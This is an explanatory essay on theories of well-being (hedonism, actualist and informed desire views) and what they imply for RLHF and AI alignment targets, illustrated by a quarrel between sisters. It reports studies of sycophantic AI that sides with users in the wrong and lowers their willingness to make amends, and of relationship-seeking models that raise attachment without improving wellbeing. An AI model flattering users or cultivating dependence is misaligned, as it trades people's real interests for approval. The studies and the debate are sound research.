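# Theories of well-being behind AI alignment targets: desire satisfaction, informed desire and objective lists

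## What well-being is, and what training on human feedback records

Well-being, or welfare, is what is good for a person in itself, not merely as a means to something else. Philosophers have disagreed since Plato's time about what it consists of. Some say pleasure, and some say getting what one wants. Others say it consists of goods such as knowledge and friendship, which they think benefit even people who do not want them.

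Philosophers, and later welfare economists, have long asked what well-being is. The question now also bears on the design of AI assistants, because anyone who builds a system to serve people needs some account of what serving them involves. A system's alignment target is whatever its developers want it to conform to, such as a user's instructions, preferences, interests or values. Developers shape assistants partly by asking people which of two answers is better, and it is not obvious how much they can learn about anyone's well-being that way.

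### What "good for" means

Well-being is what is good for a person in itself, not just as a means to something else. Money is the usual example of a good that is only a means, because it benefits its owner through what it buys. Philosophers use the word "well-being" more broadly than people do in everyday speech, where it mostly concerns health. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, health may be part of a person's well-being but is hardly all of it. Well-being can also be negative, as it is for someone in unrelieved agony. We can assess it at a moment or over a whole life, so an evening can go well during a bad year.

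What is good for a person also differs from what is morally right. Giving money to a development charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive the help, but whether it is good for the donor is an open question. The distinction matters for AI because "the assistant did right by her" can mean that it benefited her or that it behaved ethically, and an assistant could do either without the other.

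Most discussions of well-being start from the three families of theories that the philosopher Derek Parfit described in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984). According to hedonistic theories, what is best for someone is what would make their life happiest. According to desire-fulfilment theories, now often called desire satisfaction theories, it is what would best fulfil their desires throughout life. According to objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want the good things or want to avoid the bad ones.

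This division has become standard, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that it can hide other ways of sorting the views. It mixes the question of which things make up well-being with the question of what makes those things good. A hedonist and a desire theorist might both put pleasant experiences on the list, but the hedonist would say they are good because they are pleasant, and the desire theorist would say they are good because people want them. The two will give different advice only when what people want differs from what they enjoy.

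### From a comparison to a score

Preference learning trains an AI system on people's judgments of which of its outputs is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method in three stages. Developers start with a language model that can already answer a user's questions. They collect human comparisons of its answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Then they train the language model to produce answers that score high.

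Developers often pay raters to compare answers by following detailed instructions. Applications also collect judgments from ordinary users, either by showing two answers side by side or by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer. Some rating forms let people record how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce this to a simple choice between the two before fitting the reward model. The chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

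To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(rA - rB))).

Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers and 73 prefer A. Setting the probability of preferring A to 0.73 and solving for the reward gap gives rA - rB = ln(0.73 / 0.27), which is about 1.0. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90 to 10 split gives about 2.2. Real datasets seldom contain 100 judgments of one pair, so developers fit the scores across many pairs, choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

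The gap of 1.0 doesn't depend on why the 73 raters preferred A. It would be the same if 40 of them found A clearer, 20 liked its tone and 13 misread B, or if all 73 thought A would do the user more good. A second textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also notes that people make these comparisons under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, and that a rater may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident.

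The gap between two reward scores measures how far raters agree, not how much the choice matters to anyone. If 73 of 100 raters slightly prefer A, the gap is 1.0 even if A would badly harm the other 27. The scores also have no natural zero, because adding five points to every score leaves all the predicted choices the same. Well-being does have a zero, since some things make a life worse. A reward model can therefore rank A above B when both answers would leave the user worse off than no answer would.

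In the last stage, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The score is at best a stand-in for what developers care about, so too much of this training can make answers worse. Developers therefore limit how much it changes the model.

Much current training supplements human comparisons with synthetic data, which other AI models produce. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model uses a written principle to pick the better of two answers, and its picks then serve as the comparisons. Developers also write rubrics, which list criteria for a good reply to a particular prompt, and have a model grade answers against them. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but low in bias, while synthetic data is low in noise but more biased. Unlike a bare vote, a written principle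 includes a reason for preferring one answer. But somebody has to choose the principle, and if it mentions the user's good, that person needs a view of what the user's good is.

### The case of the sisters

Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister and cut off contact. She describes the quarrel to an assistant and asks whether she was right. In answer A, the assistant tells her that she set a healthy boundary and owes nobody an apology. In answer B, it explains how the quarrel may have looked to her sister. The woman rates A higher.

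Getting from that rating to the conclusion that A was better for her takes three steps:

1. Her rating shows a preference for A over B.
2. That preference reflects what she wants.
3. Getting what she wants is good for her.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people's ratings often don't reflect their preferences. Decades of behavioural research have found that people answer questions on which they hold no opinion, make up preferences on the spot from contextual cues, and read the same question in different ways. In RLHF data, dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Many labels therefore depend on which annotators were in the pool, though this doesn't show which verdicts were right. The woman probably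 has an opinion about her own quarrel, but she may well have formed her view of the two answers in the few seconds it took to read them, and might rate them differently the next morning.

Even a settled preference for A may be a poor guide to what she wants. She wants reassurance tonight, but she may also want to know whether she behaved badly, and she may want her sister at her wedding. She is asked only which of these texts is better, and she can answer without considering any of her larger aims. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the answers. Separating the two roles might reduce sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user without good grounds. A stranger would have less reason to enjoy A, but would also know less about the sister and would not have to live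 with the result.

The last step, from what she wants to what is good for her, assumes that satisfying a want benefits the person who has it. This is a thesis about well-being, and the three families of theory disagree about it. More raters, better forms and cleaner data could all improve the evidence for the other two steps, but they would not establish this thesis.

### Gabriel's six targets

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, asks what an assistant should follow if not the bare request. He distinguishes six possible targets, mostly with one person and one AI system in mind. The last column of the table below applies them to the sisters.

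| Target | What the assistant goes by | In the sisters case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The literal request | She asked for a verdict, so it gives one |
| Expressed intentions | What she means by the request | It works out whether she is after a verdict, comfort or advice |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | It gives more answers like A |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | It gives the answer she would ask for if she knew her sister's side |
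| Interests or well-being | What is best for her, objectively speaking | It considers what the estrangement does to her life |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | It also counts the sister's claims |

Instructions fail through literalness, as King Midas found when everything he touched turned to gold. Intentions are better, but people can intend foolish or harmful things, and a fast system may have to act where nobody has formed an intention at all. Revealed preferences have the advantage that the data exist: an observer can work from what people do. (A rating sits a little to one side of this. It is a stated comparison, which training then treats much like a choice.)

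Gabriel gives three main reasons not to stop there. People prefer things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction, or because they discount the future too steeply. They also have preferences about how other people should live, some of them malicious. And preferences adapt, so people with few opportunities may come to want little. Another obstacle is technical. Many different sets of preferences would explain the same behaviour, and choosing among them requires contested assumptions about how rational people are.

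Using informed preferences would remove the errors that come from missing facts and bad reasoning. But the developer would have to supply a way to filter out those errors, because the observed choices do not contain one. Harmful preferences could also remain, since on David Hume's view of reason, full information and sound means-end reasoning are compatible with any goal, including self-harm. One could require that rational people also have worthwhile goals, but philosophers disagree about which goals those are, and Gabriel thinks it better to look for a target that people disagree about less.

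Gabriel next considers interests, by which he means goods such as health, security, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. He argues that people differ less about these than about what reason requires. An assistant with this target would not help its user to self-harm. But he objects that interests can conflict with morality, since stealing may be in my interest even if I am not entitled to steal. Interests alone also do not settle whose interests count or how to trade one person's good against another's, and they may leave out things such as the value of the natural world. He therefore settles on values, in the form of principles that can let users direct an AI within limits. Since people hold different moral beliefs, he looks for principles they could accept as fair rather than trying to identify the one true moral theory. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*,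 Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) later hold that assistants must answer to the competing claims of users, developers and society.

None of this shows that interests are the wrong account of what is good for the user, because the theft example depends on the difference between benefiting someone and acting rightly. A desire theorist would object earlier in the argument, where Gabriel equates well-being with what is objectively best. Some desire theorists hold that the woman's well-being is what she would want if fully informed, so for them well-being is not a separate target from informed desire.

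Developers' own documents do not settle the matter. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to shape its assistant Claude, tells the model to attend to a user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing, including long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic. It tells Claude to balance these considerations, which cover several of Gabriel's targets and may well conflict in the sisters case.

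If an assistant aims at something beyond the woman's present preferences, someone has to decide what her interests are. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to actively support human flourishing, and note that preference-based methods don't technically favor one value system over another. To avoid paternalism, which means overriding or steering people's choices for their own good, they would leave the decision to users. Some people could choose an assistant that follows instructions, and others one that holds them to their longer-term goals. If the woman had told her assistant months ago to challenge her when she is angry, Answer B would carry out her own wish, but that wish is also a preference, and she could have been wrong about it.

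### The norms of a good assistant

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the search for the right set of preferences. They call four assumptions "preferentist": that people roughly act to satisfy their preferences, that rationality means maximising expected utility, that aligning an AI system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and that aligning it with many people means satisfying their preferences in aggregate.

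Their case against the assumption about a single person begins with the claim that people's preferences derive from their reasons and values, which are more basic. Preferences also change. When a change comes from learning, an assistant can aim at what the person would want with better information. But some changes don't come from better information. If the woman stops missing her sister after two years of silence, her new preference is no better informed than the old one, and nothing in either preference determines which one an assistant should serve. A system that aims to satisfy current preferences may also shift them in undesirable ways.

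Raters in RLHF typically judge qualities such as how well a response follows the instructions or how harmless it is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments, meaning judgments about whether something is a good answer of its type, not whether it is good for the user as a whole. On their interpretation, the ratings are evidence about a standard, and that standard is the real target. This fits paid raters who are given a guideline. It fits the woman less well, since nobody gave her one, and her higher rating for A may reflect little more than relief.

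For general-purpose systems, they propose the norms of a good assistant as the target. Such an assistant does not assume it knows a person's preferences for certain, or carelessly apply preferences from one setting to another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and does not pretend to know the best option. It respects the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values develop without manipulation. It also respects other people, and might dissuade a user who wishes someone harm out of anger. Preferences remain useful on this account because a system can learn the norms from them and needs to know each user's preferences in order to help.

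These norms favour an answer closer to B than to A, in which the assistant takes the woman's hurt seriously, says that it has heard only one side, and leaves the decision to her. They do not specify how hard to press the sister's side on someone who has asked for support. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the content of such standards to negotiation among the people with a stake in them. To decide whether an assistant that affirms the woman has served her well, those people would need a view on how much her comfort counts against what she would want on reflection, and on whether a relationship with her sister is good for her even if she no longer wants one.

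## Pleasure and getting what one wants

When the woman rated answer A above answer B, she may have meant that she enjoyed it or that it was what she wanted to hear. Hedonists think enjoyment makes a life go well, and desire theorists think getting what one wants does. On either view, her rating is weaker evidence of what is good for her than it seems.

### Hedonism and the experience machine

Hedonism is the theory that well-being consists only in pleasure and the absence of pain. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, the value of a pleasure depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts, and a life goes better the more its pleasures exceed its pains. The view is appealing because it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who gets no enjoyment from it.

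Pleasure is harder to define. Bentham tended to treat it as a sensation, but eating a hamburger, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo have no clear feeling in common. One alternative is to define pleasures as experiences that a person wants to continue. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, hedonism is then quite hard to distinguish from a desire theory.

The best-known objection comes from Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives. A person on the machine might feel that they were writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. They would not know they were on it, and it would never break down. If only experience matters, plugging in should be an excellent choice. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake, because people want to do certain things and be a certain way, not just feel as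 if they were.

One hedonist reply is to explain why most people recoil from the machine. People who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it, because they cannot lose themselves in a book or a game while trying to maximise their enjoyment. They will probably enjoy life more if they believe such activities are valuable apart from the pleasure. A hedonist can therefore expect people to hold this belief, and to refuse the machine because of it, even if the belief is false. This weakens the reaction as evidence against hedonism but does not show that it is mistaken, because the belief could be true as well as useful.

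The sisters case can be changed to resemble the experience machine. Suppose answer A wrongly convinces the woman that her sister was entirely to blame, and this belief makes her happier for the rest of her life. A hedonist has to say that A was better for her. But that is a lot to suppose, because the estrangement may bring her years of loneliness. Hedonists count the pleasures and pains of a whole life, but she rated the answer within moments of reading it.

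### Whether ratings track pleasure

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well early ratings hold up. Every weekday for four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked with an AI model for five to ten minutes. The researchers used a steering vector, an adjustment to the model's internal activations, to produce five versions of the model, and randomly assigned each participant to one. The coldest version was formal and avoided any relationship with the user. The warmest joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have personal experiences.

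After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19, so about half the change came from participants finding the latter more engaging over time. Participants found the two kinds about equally helpful throughout.

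Attachment grew over the same month. Each week participants reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended. This sadness rose in every group, but faster among people with relationship-seeking models. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. People who had used the relationship-seeking models also finished the month about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, yet they felt less understood by the AI as the weeks went on.

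Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but in 23% of participants wanting rose while liking fell. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person would show this pattern.

None of this detectably improved people's psychosocial health. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general well-being into a score for emotional health, and the estimated effect of relationship-seeking AI on that score was zero, give or take 0.05 standard deviations. The effect on loneliness and social connection was also indistinguishable from zero. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm model, but this benefit shrank with repetition.

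A hedonist could defend the ratings on the grounds that their order was correct, since people still found the warm models more engaging after 20 sessions. But the early ratings overstated the difference, and developers typically collect ratings after a single interaction. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the warm models' remaining lead would have disappeared after about 11 more sessions, but nobody measured that. A hedonist would also have to subtract the sadness people felt at parting, which no rating of a first conversation can include. These results are evidence against using early ratings to measure pleasure, but not against hedonism itself.

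### Which desires count

Desire satisfaction theory gives a simple explanation of what is wrong with the experience machine. Someone in the machine who wants to write a great novel does not write one, so their desire is not satisfied. The actualist version of the theory counts the desires a person in fact has, however ill-informed or odd.

The philosopher Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, sets out a simple form of it. Only intrinsic desires count, meaning desires for something for its own sake. If I want to turn on the CD player only because I want to hear the Pixies, hearing the Pixies is what benefits me. Each satisfied desire adds to well-being in proportion to its strength, and each frustrated one subtracts in the same way:

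well-being = total strength of satisfied desires − total strength of frustrated desires.

Suppose the woman wants reassurance with a strength of 4 and wants her sister back with a strength of 6. If answer A reassures her but prolongs the quarrel, her total is 4 − 6 = −2. If answer B denies her reassurance but leads to a reconciliation, her total is 6 − 4 = 2. These numbers are invented, and a full calculation would also include how long each desire lasts. On Heathwood's version, a person must still want the thing when she gets it. If she longs for a reconciliation this year but gets one after she has stopped caring, it does not add to her well-being.

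Philosophers usually count a desire as satisfied when the thing wanted happens, whether or not the person finds out. Parfit thought the unrestricted theory, on which satisfying any of a person's desires makes their life go better, was too broad. He imagined meeting a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without Parfit's knowing. The unrestricted theory implies that the cure made Parfit's life go better, which he found implausible.

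One could count only desires about one's own life. The philosopher Mark Overvold proposed counting only desires for things that could happen only while the person exists. That excludes the stranger's cure, but Heathwood objects in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that it also excludes a fan's desire for her team to win. He suggests requiring that the person be aware of getting what they want. The fan then benefits when she sees her team win, and Parfit benefits only if he hears about the cure. But if a man badly wants his wife to be faithful and she has an affair that he never discovers, many people would say it harms him, which is hard to explain if awareness is required. Other philosophers accept that the cure benefits Parfit.

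Ratings cannot settle the dispute, because people can only rate what they know about. If answer A leads the woman to send a cold message that hurts her sister, and she never learns that it did, her later ratings will not reflect the hurt. On the unrestricted theory, it could still be a loss for her if she wants her sister not to be hurt.

Parfit's other case concerns how to add desires up. He imagines offering to inject someone with an addictive drug. The person will wake every morning with a very strong desire for another injection, and Parfit will supply the drug for life. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, though going without one would soon become very painful. If we measure well-being by adding up single desires, the addiction would be a benefit because it satisfies a very strong desire every day, but few people would accept the offer.

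Parfit concluded that a desire theorist should appeal to global desires, which concern a whole life or a large part of it. Most people would prefer a life without drug addiction, and that preference would outrank any number of satisfied daily desires for the drug. But some people never form desires about their lives as a whole. Global desires can also include self-sacrifice. Suppose a man diverts a runaway trolley onto himself to save five strangers, because that is the outcome he most prefers. If the best life for him is the one he most prefers, dying was in his interest. Adding up single desires avoids this result, because his death prevented all the satisfactions he would have had later, but it again implies that an addict can be better off addicted because the drug satisfies so many desires.

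The choice between the two methods matters for any product that creates demand for itself. People who spent a month with a relationship-seeking model came to want more AI companionship. If well-being is the sum of satisfied single desires, a company benefits its users by creating that desire and then repeatedly satisfying it. If global desires determine well-being, the company benefits them only if they want a life that includes an AI companion.

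### Wanting things that are bad for you

A more common objection is that people often want things that are bad for them. A thirsty man wants to drink from a river, unaware that it is polluted. Another knows he needs dental work and wants to avoid the drill. Heathwood calls such desires defective and puts the objection as a short argument:

1. Some desires do not make people better off when they are satisfied.
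2. If actualist desire theory is true, there are no such desires.
3. So actualist desire theory is false.

Counting only intrinsic desires removes part of the problem. If the man wants river water only as a means to quench his thirst, that desire does not count. But he may want to quench his thirst for its own sake, so Heathwood mainly replies that the desires the man frustrates by drinking outweigh the one he satisfies. He quenches his thirst but then spends days wanting not to be sick. An actualist can agree that he should not have drunk, so the second premise is false if "better off" means better off overall.

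The objector could mean instead that satisfying the thirst was not good even in itself. Heathwood answers by comparing two stretches of the man's life that both end before any sickness begins. He has drunk in one and is still thirsty in the other. The one in which he has drunk is plainly better for him, so the thirst was not defective in that sense and the first premise is false.

Malicious desires are harder to handle, because they can be satisfied without frustrating anything else the person wants. Heathwood considers a terrorist who wants nothing more than to see children suffer, and gets his wish. Heathwood accepts that this man is well off, but argues that his life is terrible by other measures, such as virtue, and that part of what outrages us is that such a bad person is doing so well. This reply will not persuade readers who think cruelty can never benefit the cruel, but it is consistent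 with the distinction between what is good for someone and what is right. Heathwood still thinks the simple theory is probably false, because of cases like the stranger's cure.

This defence lets a desire theorist criticise answer A without claiming to know better than the woman what is good for her. Her desire for comfort was real, and satisfying it was good in itself. If the answer also led her to lose a sister she wanted back, it was bad for her overall. To find that out, a developer would need to know about all her desires over the following years, but the rating reflects only one choice on one evening.

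### Choosing and being attracted

The defence so far assumes that we can tell what someone desires. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) argues that the word "desire" covers two states. In the behavioural sense, to want something is to be disposed to try to get it, so anyone who does something voluntarily wants to do it. In the other sense, a person wants something only if they are genuinely attracted to it and find the prospect appealing.

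Heathwood illustrates the difference with a story from the philosopher Justin Gosling. After a morning's work, a man longs to go for a walk in the country. A note arrives from an acquaintance who is deeply depressed and asks him to come round, and he goes with a sinking heart. He wanted to make the visit in the sense that he chose it freely, but only the walk attracted him. Heathwood proposes that only attraction counts towards well-being. On this view, the man sacrificed some of his own well-being to do the decent thing, as most people would say he did. A theory based on choices would imply that he got what he most wanted.

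Heathwood uses the same distinction to answer the addiction case. As Parfit describes the addict, the drug seems to hold no appeal for him, so the daily injections do him no good. If the drug did appeal to him and had no bad effects, Heathwood thinks taking it would be more like a new hobby than an addiction, and would benefit him.

How strong a desire is also depends on which sense of desire is meant. In the behavioural sense, it depends on what the person would choose the desired thing over. A museum visitor who hears people talking about dinosaurs would choose not being eaten by one over almost anything else. If that were the relevant measure, overhearing the conversation would make her far better off, because it would give her a very strong desire that was already satisfied. But she knows there is no danger and feels no enthusiasm at the thought, so on Heathwood's view she gains nothing.

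Economists have tended to prefer the behavioural sense of desire, partly because they can observe choices. Heathwood replies that making welfare easier to measure does not make a theory more likely to be true. He also accepts that nothing could benefit a being that had goals but no attraction to anything, such as one that played chess to win but did not mind losing.

*Desire-Fulfillment Theory* connects attraction with what psychologists call liking, and behavioural desire with what they call wanting. This distinction fits the four-week trial imperfectly, because the trial's main measure of wanting was sadness at the end of a conversation, and people who are sad to see something end may well be attracted to it. So the trial does not show that the users' growing demand for companionship reflected nothing good for them.

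A rating is a choice between texts, so it most directly shows a behavioural desire. A paid rater following a guideline may pick an answer with no more enthusiasm than Gosling's man felt about his visit. The woman probably did find answer A appealing, but she may be more strongly attracted to having her sister at her wedding, which the form did not cover. A desire theorist can therefore argue that training on ratings makes the model better at producing texts that people pick, but does not serve desire at all.

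For many everyday requests, training a model on people's preferences does help them get what they want. Someone who wants a program to run will usually prefer code that works, and a model that learns from that choice will help the next person get working code. The claim that such training fails to give people what they want is more convincing for personal advice, where an answer can please its reader and still damage something she cares about more.

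### What people prefer to hear about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied quarrels much like the sisters'. They first tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

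They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or criticised it. In the third, 800 participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a critical AI model. The sycophantic model affirmed users about as often as commercial systems do.

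People who got the affirming replies were more convinced that they had been right, by 43% and 62% in the imagined quarrels and by 25% in the real ones (about one point on a seven-point scale). They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 21% and 28% in the imagined quarrels and 10% in the real ones. Yet they rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, reported 6% to 9% more trust in the AI, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Training an AI on those quality ratings would therefore favour the replies that left people less willing to make up.

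The experiments had no neutral condition, because readers often took neutral replies as approval, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from affirmation making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions straight after the exchange, not later behaviour, and some participants may still have apologised a week later.

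Unlike those experiments, the randomised trial in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) measured well-being. It had 2,302 UK participants. About three-quarters of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes later reported following its advice. Two to three weeks after the conversation, however, their well-being was no better than that of a control group who had chatted with the model about hobbies.

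Whether the people in the sycophancy experiments lost anything depends on the theory of well-being. A hedonist would say that not apologizing left them worse off only if the continuing quarrel brought them more unhappiness than the reassurance brought comfort. An objective list theorist who includes friendship and knowledge would count both a lasting rift and a false belief about who was to blame as losses, whatever the person felt or wanted.

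An actualist desire theorist has to ask what else each person wanted. Few people look forward to apologising, so on Heathwood's later view becoming less willing to do it is not a loss in itself. They do lose something if they were attracted to having the friend or sister back. If the woman no longer wants her sister in her life, the actualist has no such desire to count, even though she might want her back if she knew how her sister saw the quarrel.

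## What one would want if better informed

According to informed desire theory, well-being consists in getting what one would want, or would want oneself to want, if one were fully informed and made no errors of reasoning. Suppose the woman would want her sister back if she knew how her sister saw the quarrel. On this theory, a reconciliation would be good for her even if she doesn't want one now. Heathwood recounts that Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian moral philosopher, considered a version in which people can foresee, emotionally as well as intellectually, what getting each thing would be like.

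Nobody can observe what a fully informed person wants, so an informed-desire theory has to explain how to work it out. Richard Brandt and Peter Railton each gave an influential answer.

### Brandt's test

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt proposed testing desires through what he called "cognitive psychotherapy". The person takes something they want for its own sake and repeatedly confronts the desire with the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. A desire that would not survive this process is irrational, and all other desires are rational.

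Brandt allows only reflection on the available information. Nobody may sway the person with prestige, evaluative language, rewards or punishments, or put them into an artificial state such as relaxation. According to Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, these rules are meant to keep out anything that could bring in someone else's values. An AI assistant would find them hard to follow. If it told the woman that a good sister would call, it would be using evaluative language, and if she regarded it as an authority, its prestige might move her more than the facts did.

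The test gives odd results for stubborn desires. Brandt accepted that people learn some desires so firmly in childhood that no amount of information would remove them, and his definition makes these desires rational. Sennett objects that an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family and his job could then have a rational desire to drink. Sennett suggests a third category for desires that the facts neither weaken nor strengthen. That would avoid calling the alcoholic's desire rational, but it would leave open whether satisfying it is good for him.

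*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* raises the opposite worry, that this sort of conditioning could gradually eliminate desires that have nothing wrong with them. Brandt answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection would actually diminish it. But hardly anyone has put their desires through this process, so his test still relies on a hypothetical case.

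Brandt came to doubt that any desire theory could measure welfare, because desires change. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (Heathwood, 2006) dates this change of mind to 1982. It illustrates the problem with a man who has wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party all his life, but whose taste changes to easy listening a week before the party. If his past desires count, playing rock and roll seems to benefit him more, which is hard to believe. Counting only what he wants now doesn't work either, because people can want something today that they will be tired of tomorrow. More information doesn't necessarily help, since a fully informed person's tastes can change too.

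### Railton's adviser

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines an improved version of a person, with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of the person's body, psychology, history and circumstances. On his account, whatever this improved version would want the actual person to want is good for that person.

Peter Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, which he can't tell from how he feels. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how much Lonnie would dislike drinking clear fluids and how quickly they would help. Given all this, he would want Lonnie to want the clear fluids.

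Another traveller, Tad, is in the same condition but wants clear fluids, and he perks up after drinking them. Both men act on their desires, so how they feel afterwards depends on how well those desires fit their interests. Railton holds that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and situation make the fluids good for him. Lonnie-Plus wants him to drink them because of those facts, much as a well-informed physicist's estimate of how fast uranium decays depends on the uranium.

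We need to ask what the adviser wants for Lonnie, not for himself, because Lonnie-Plus already knows everything and has no use for more information, while Lonnie badly needs some. Acquired tastes raise a similar difficulty. The philosopher James Griffin pointed out that he might love caviar if he fully appreciated it, but that giving it to him now, with an untrained palate, would not benefit him. An adviser who knows Griffin's palate is untrained can want him to have something else.

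Likewise, a fully informed version of the woman would gain nothing from hearing her sister's side, because she already knows it. The actual woman may need to hear it, though perhaps not tonight. If she would stop reading at the first criticism, her adviser might want the assistant to comfort her first and bring up her sister the next day. An assistant that gave her the answer her informed self would enjoy reading could fail to do this.

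### Objections to idealised desires

Brandt and Railton both assume that learning the facts has a definite effect on what a person wants. David Velleman questioned this in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), arguing that people can vividly represent the same facts in different ways, which may produce different desires. The assistant could give the woman her sister's side as a list of dates and missed calls, or describe her sister sitting in the car outside the house, unable to ring the bell. Both could be accurate, but perhaps only the second would make her want a reconciliation.

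Railton's best answer is that in many cases, how a person learns the facts does not affect what they would want. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would stop wanting to act on his craving, however he learned it. Railton hopes that many small changes of belief like this could add up to full information, though he admits this works only if their order does not affect the final result. He also allows that several options may be equally good for a person. The reply works well for dehydration and less well for family quarrels, where whoever chooses how to present the facts may also determine what the person ends up wanting.

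A second assumption is that one adviser could understand all the lives a person might lead. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable, and Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) set out his reasons in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. Some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one may make a person unable to judge another fairly. The adviser would therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a devout life after a dissolute one may be nothing like having lived it, and the procedure might drive the adviser mad. The adviser's views may also change over time, in which case each person has many advisers who disagree.

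A defender can reply that few decisions require ranking every possible life. Lonnie-Plus can know that Lonnie should drink water without having lived as a monk. This reply works for much everyday advice, but a definition of well-being must also cover hard cases, including the choice between very different lives.

Connie Rosati asks why the adviser should have any authority over the actual person. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, she holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Full information could change someone so much that the adviser no longer speaks for them. She also objects that the theory identifies people with their current motives, when some of them have ideals that conflict with those motives. The woman may hold grudges, for example, but wish she were more forgiving. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*,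 replies that such ideals are part of what motivates a person, so her adviser would start from her wish to forgive as well as from her grudge. This answers the objection about ideals but leaves open how much an adviser can change and still speak for her.

The adviser might not wish the person well. Heathwood imagines an adviser who wishes his actual self ill because he finds him so ignorant and uncultivated, and Sobel worries that an adviser accustomed to perfection would think an ordinary life not worth living. Theorists could stipulate that the adviser wants only what is good for the person, but then they would be explaining "good for" in terms of itself.

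David Enoch, in *Why Idealize?* (2005), asks why information should matter if desires make things good. We trust a witness who stood close by in good light because those conditions help people see what happened. But if a thing is good for someone because they desire it, there is no independent fact that more information could help them detect. A desire theorist can answer that people want things under some description. If a man wants the glass in front of him because he thinks it holds water, but it holds bleach, he doesn't want what is in the glass, and information ensures that he gets what he was after. Railton adds that when people doubt whether something they want is good for them, they usually suspect that they know too little. An objective list theorist can explain this doubt at least as well, by saying that people seek information to find out what is good for them. Heathwood avoids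 Enoch's question by counting only actual desires.

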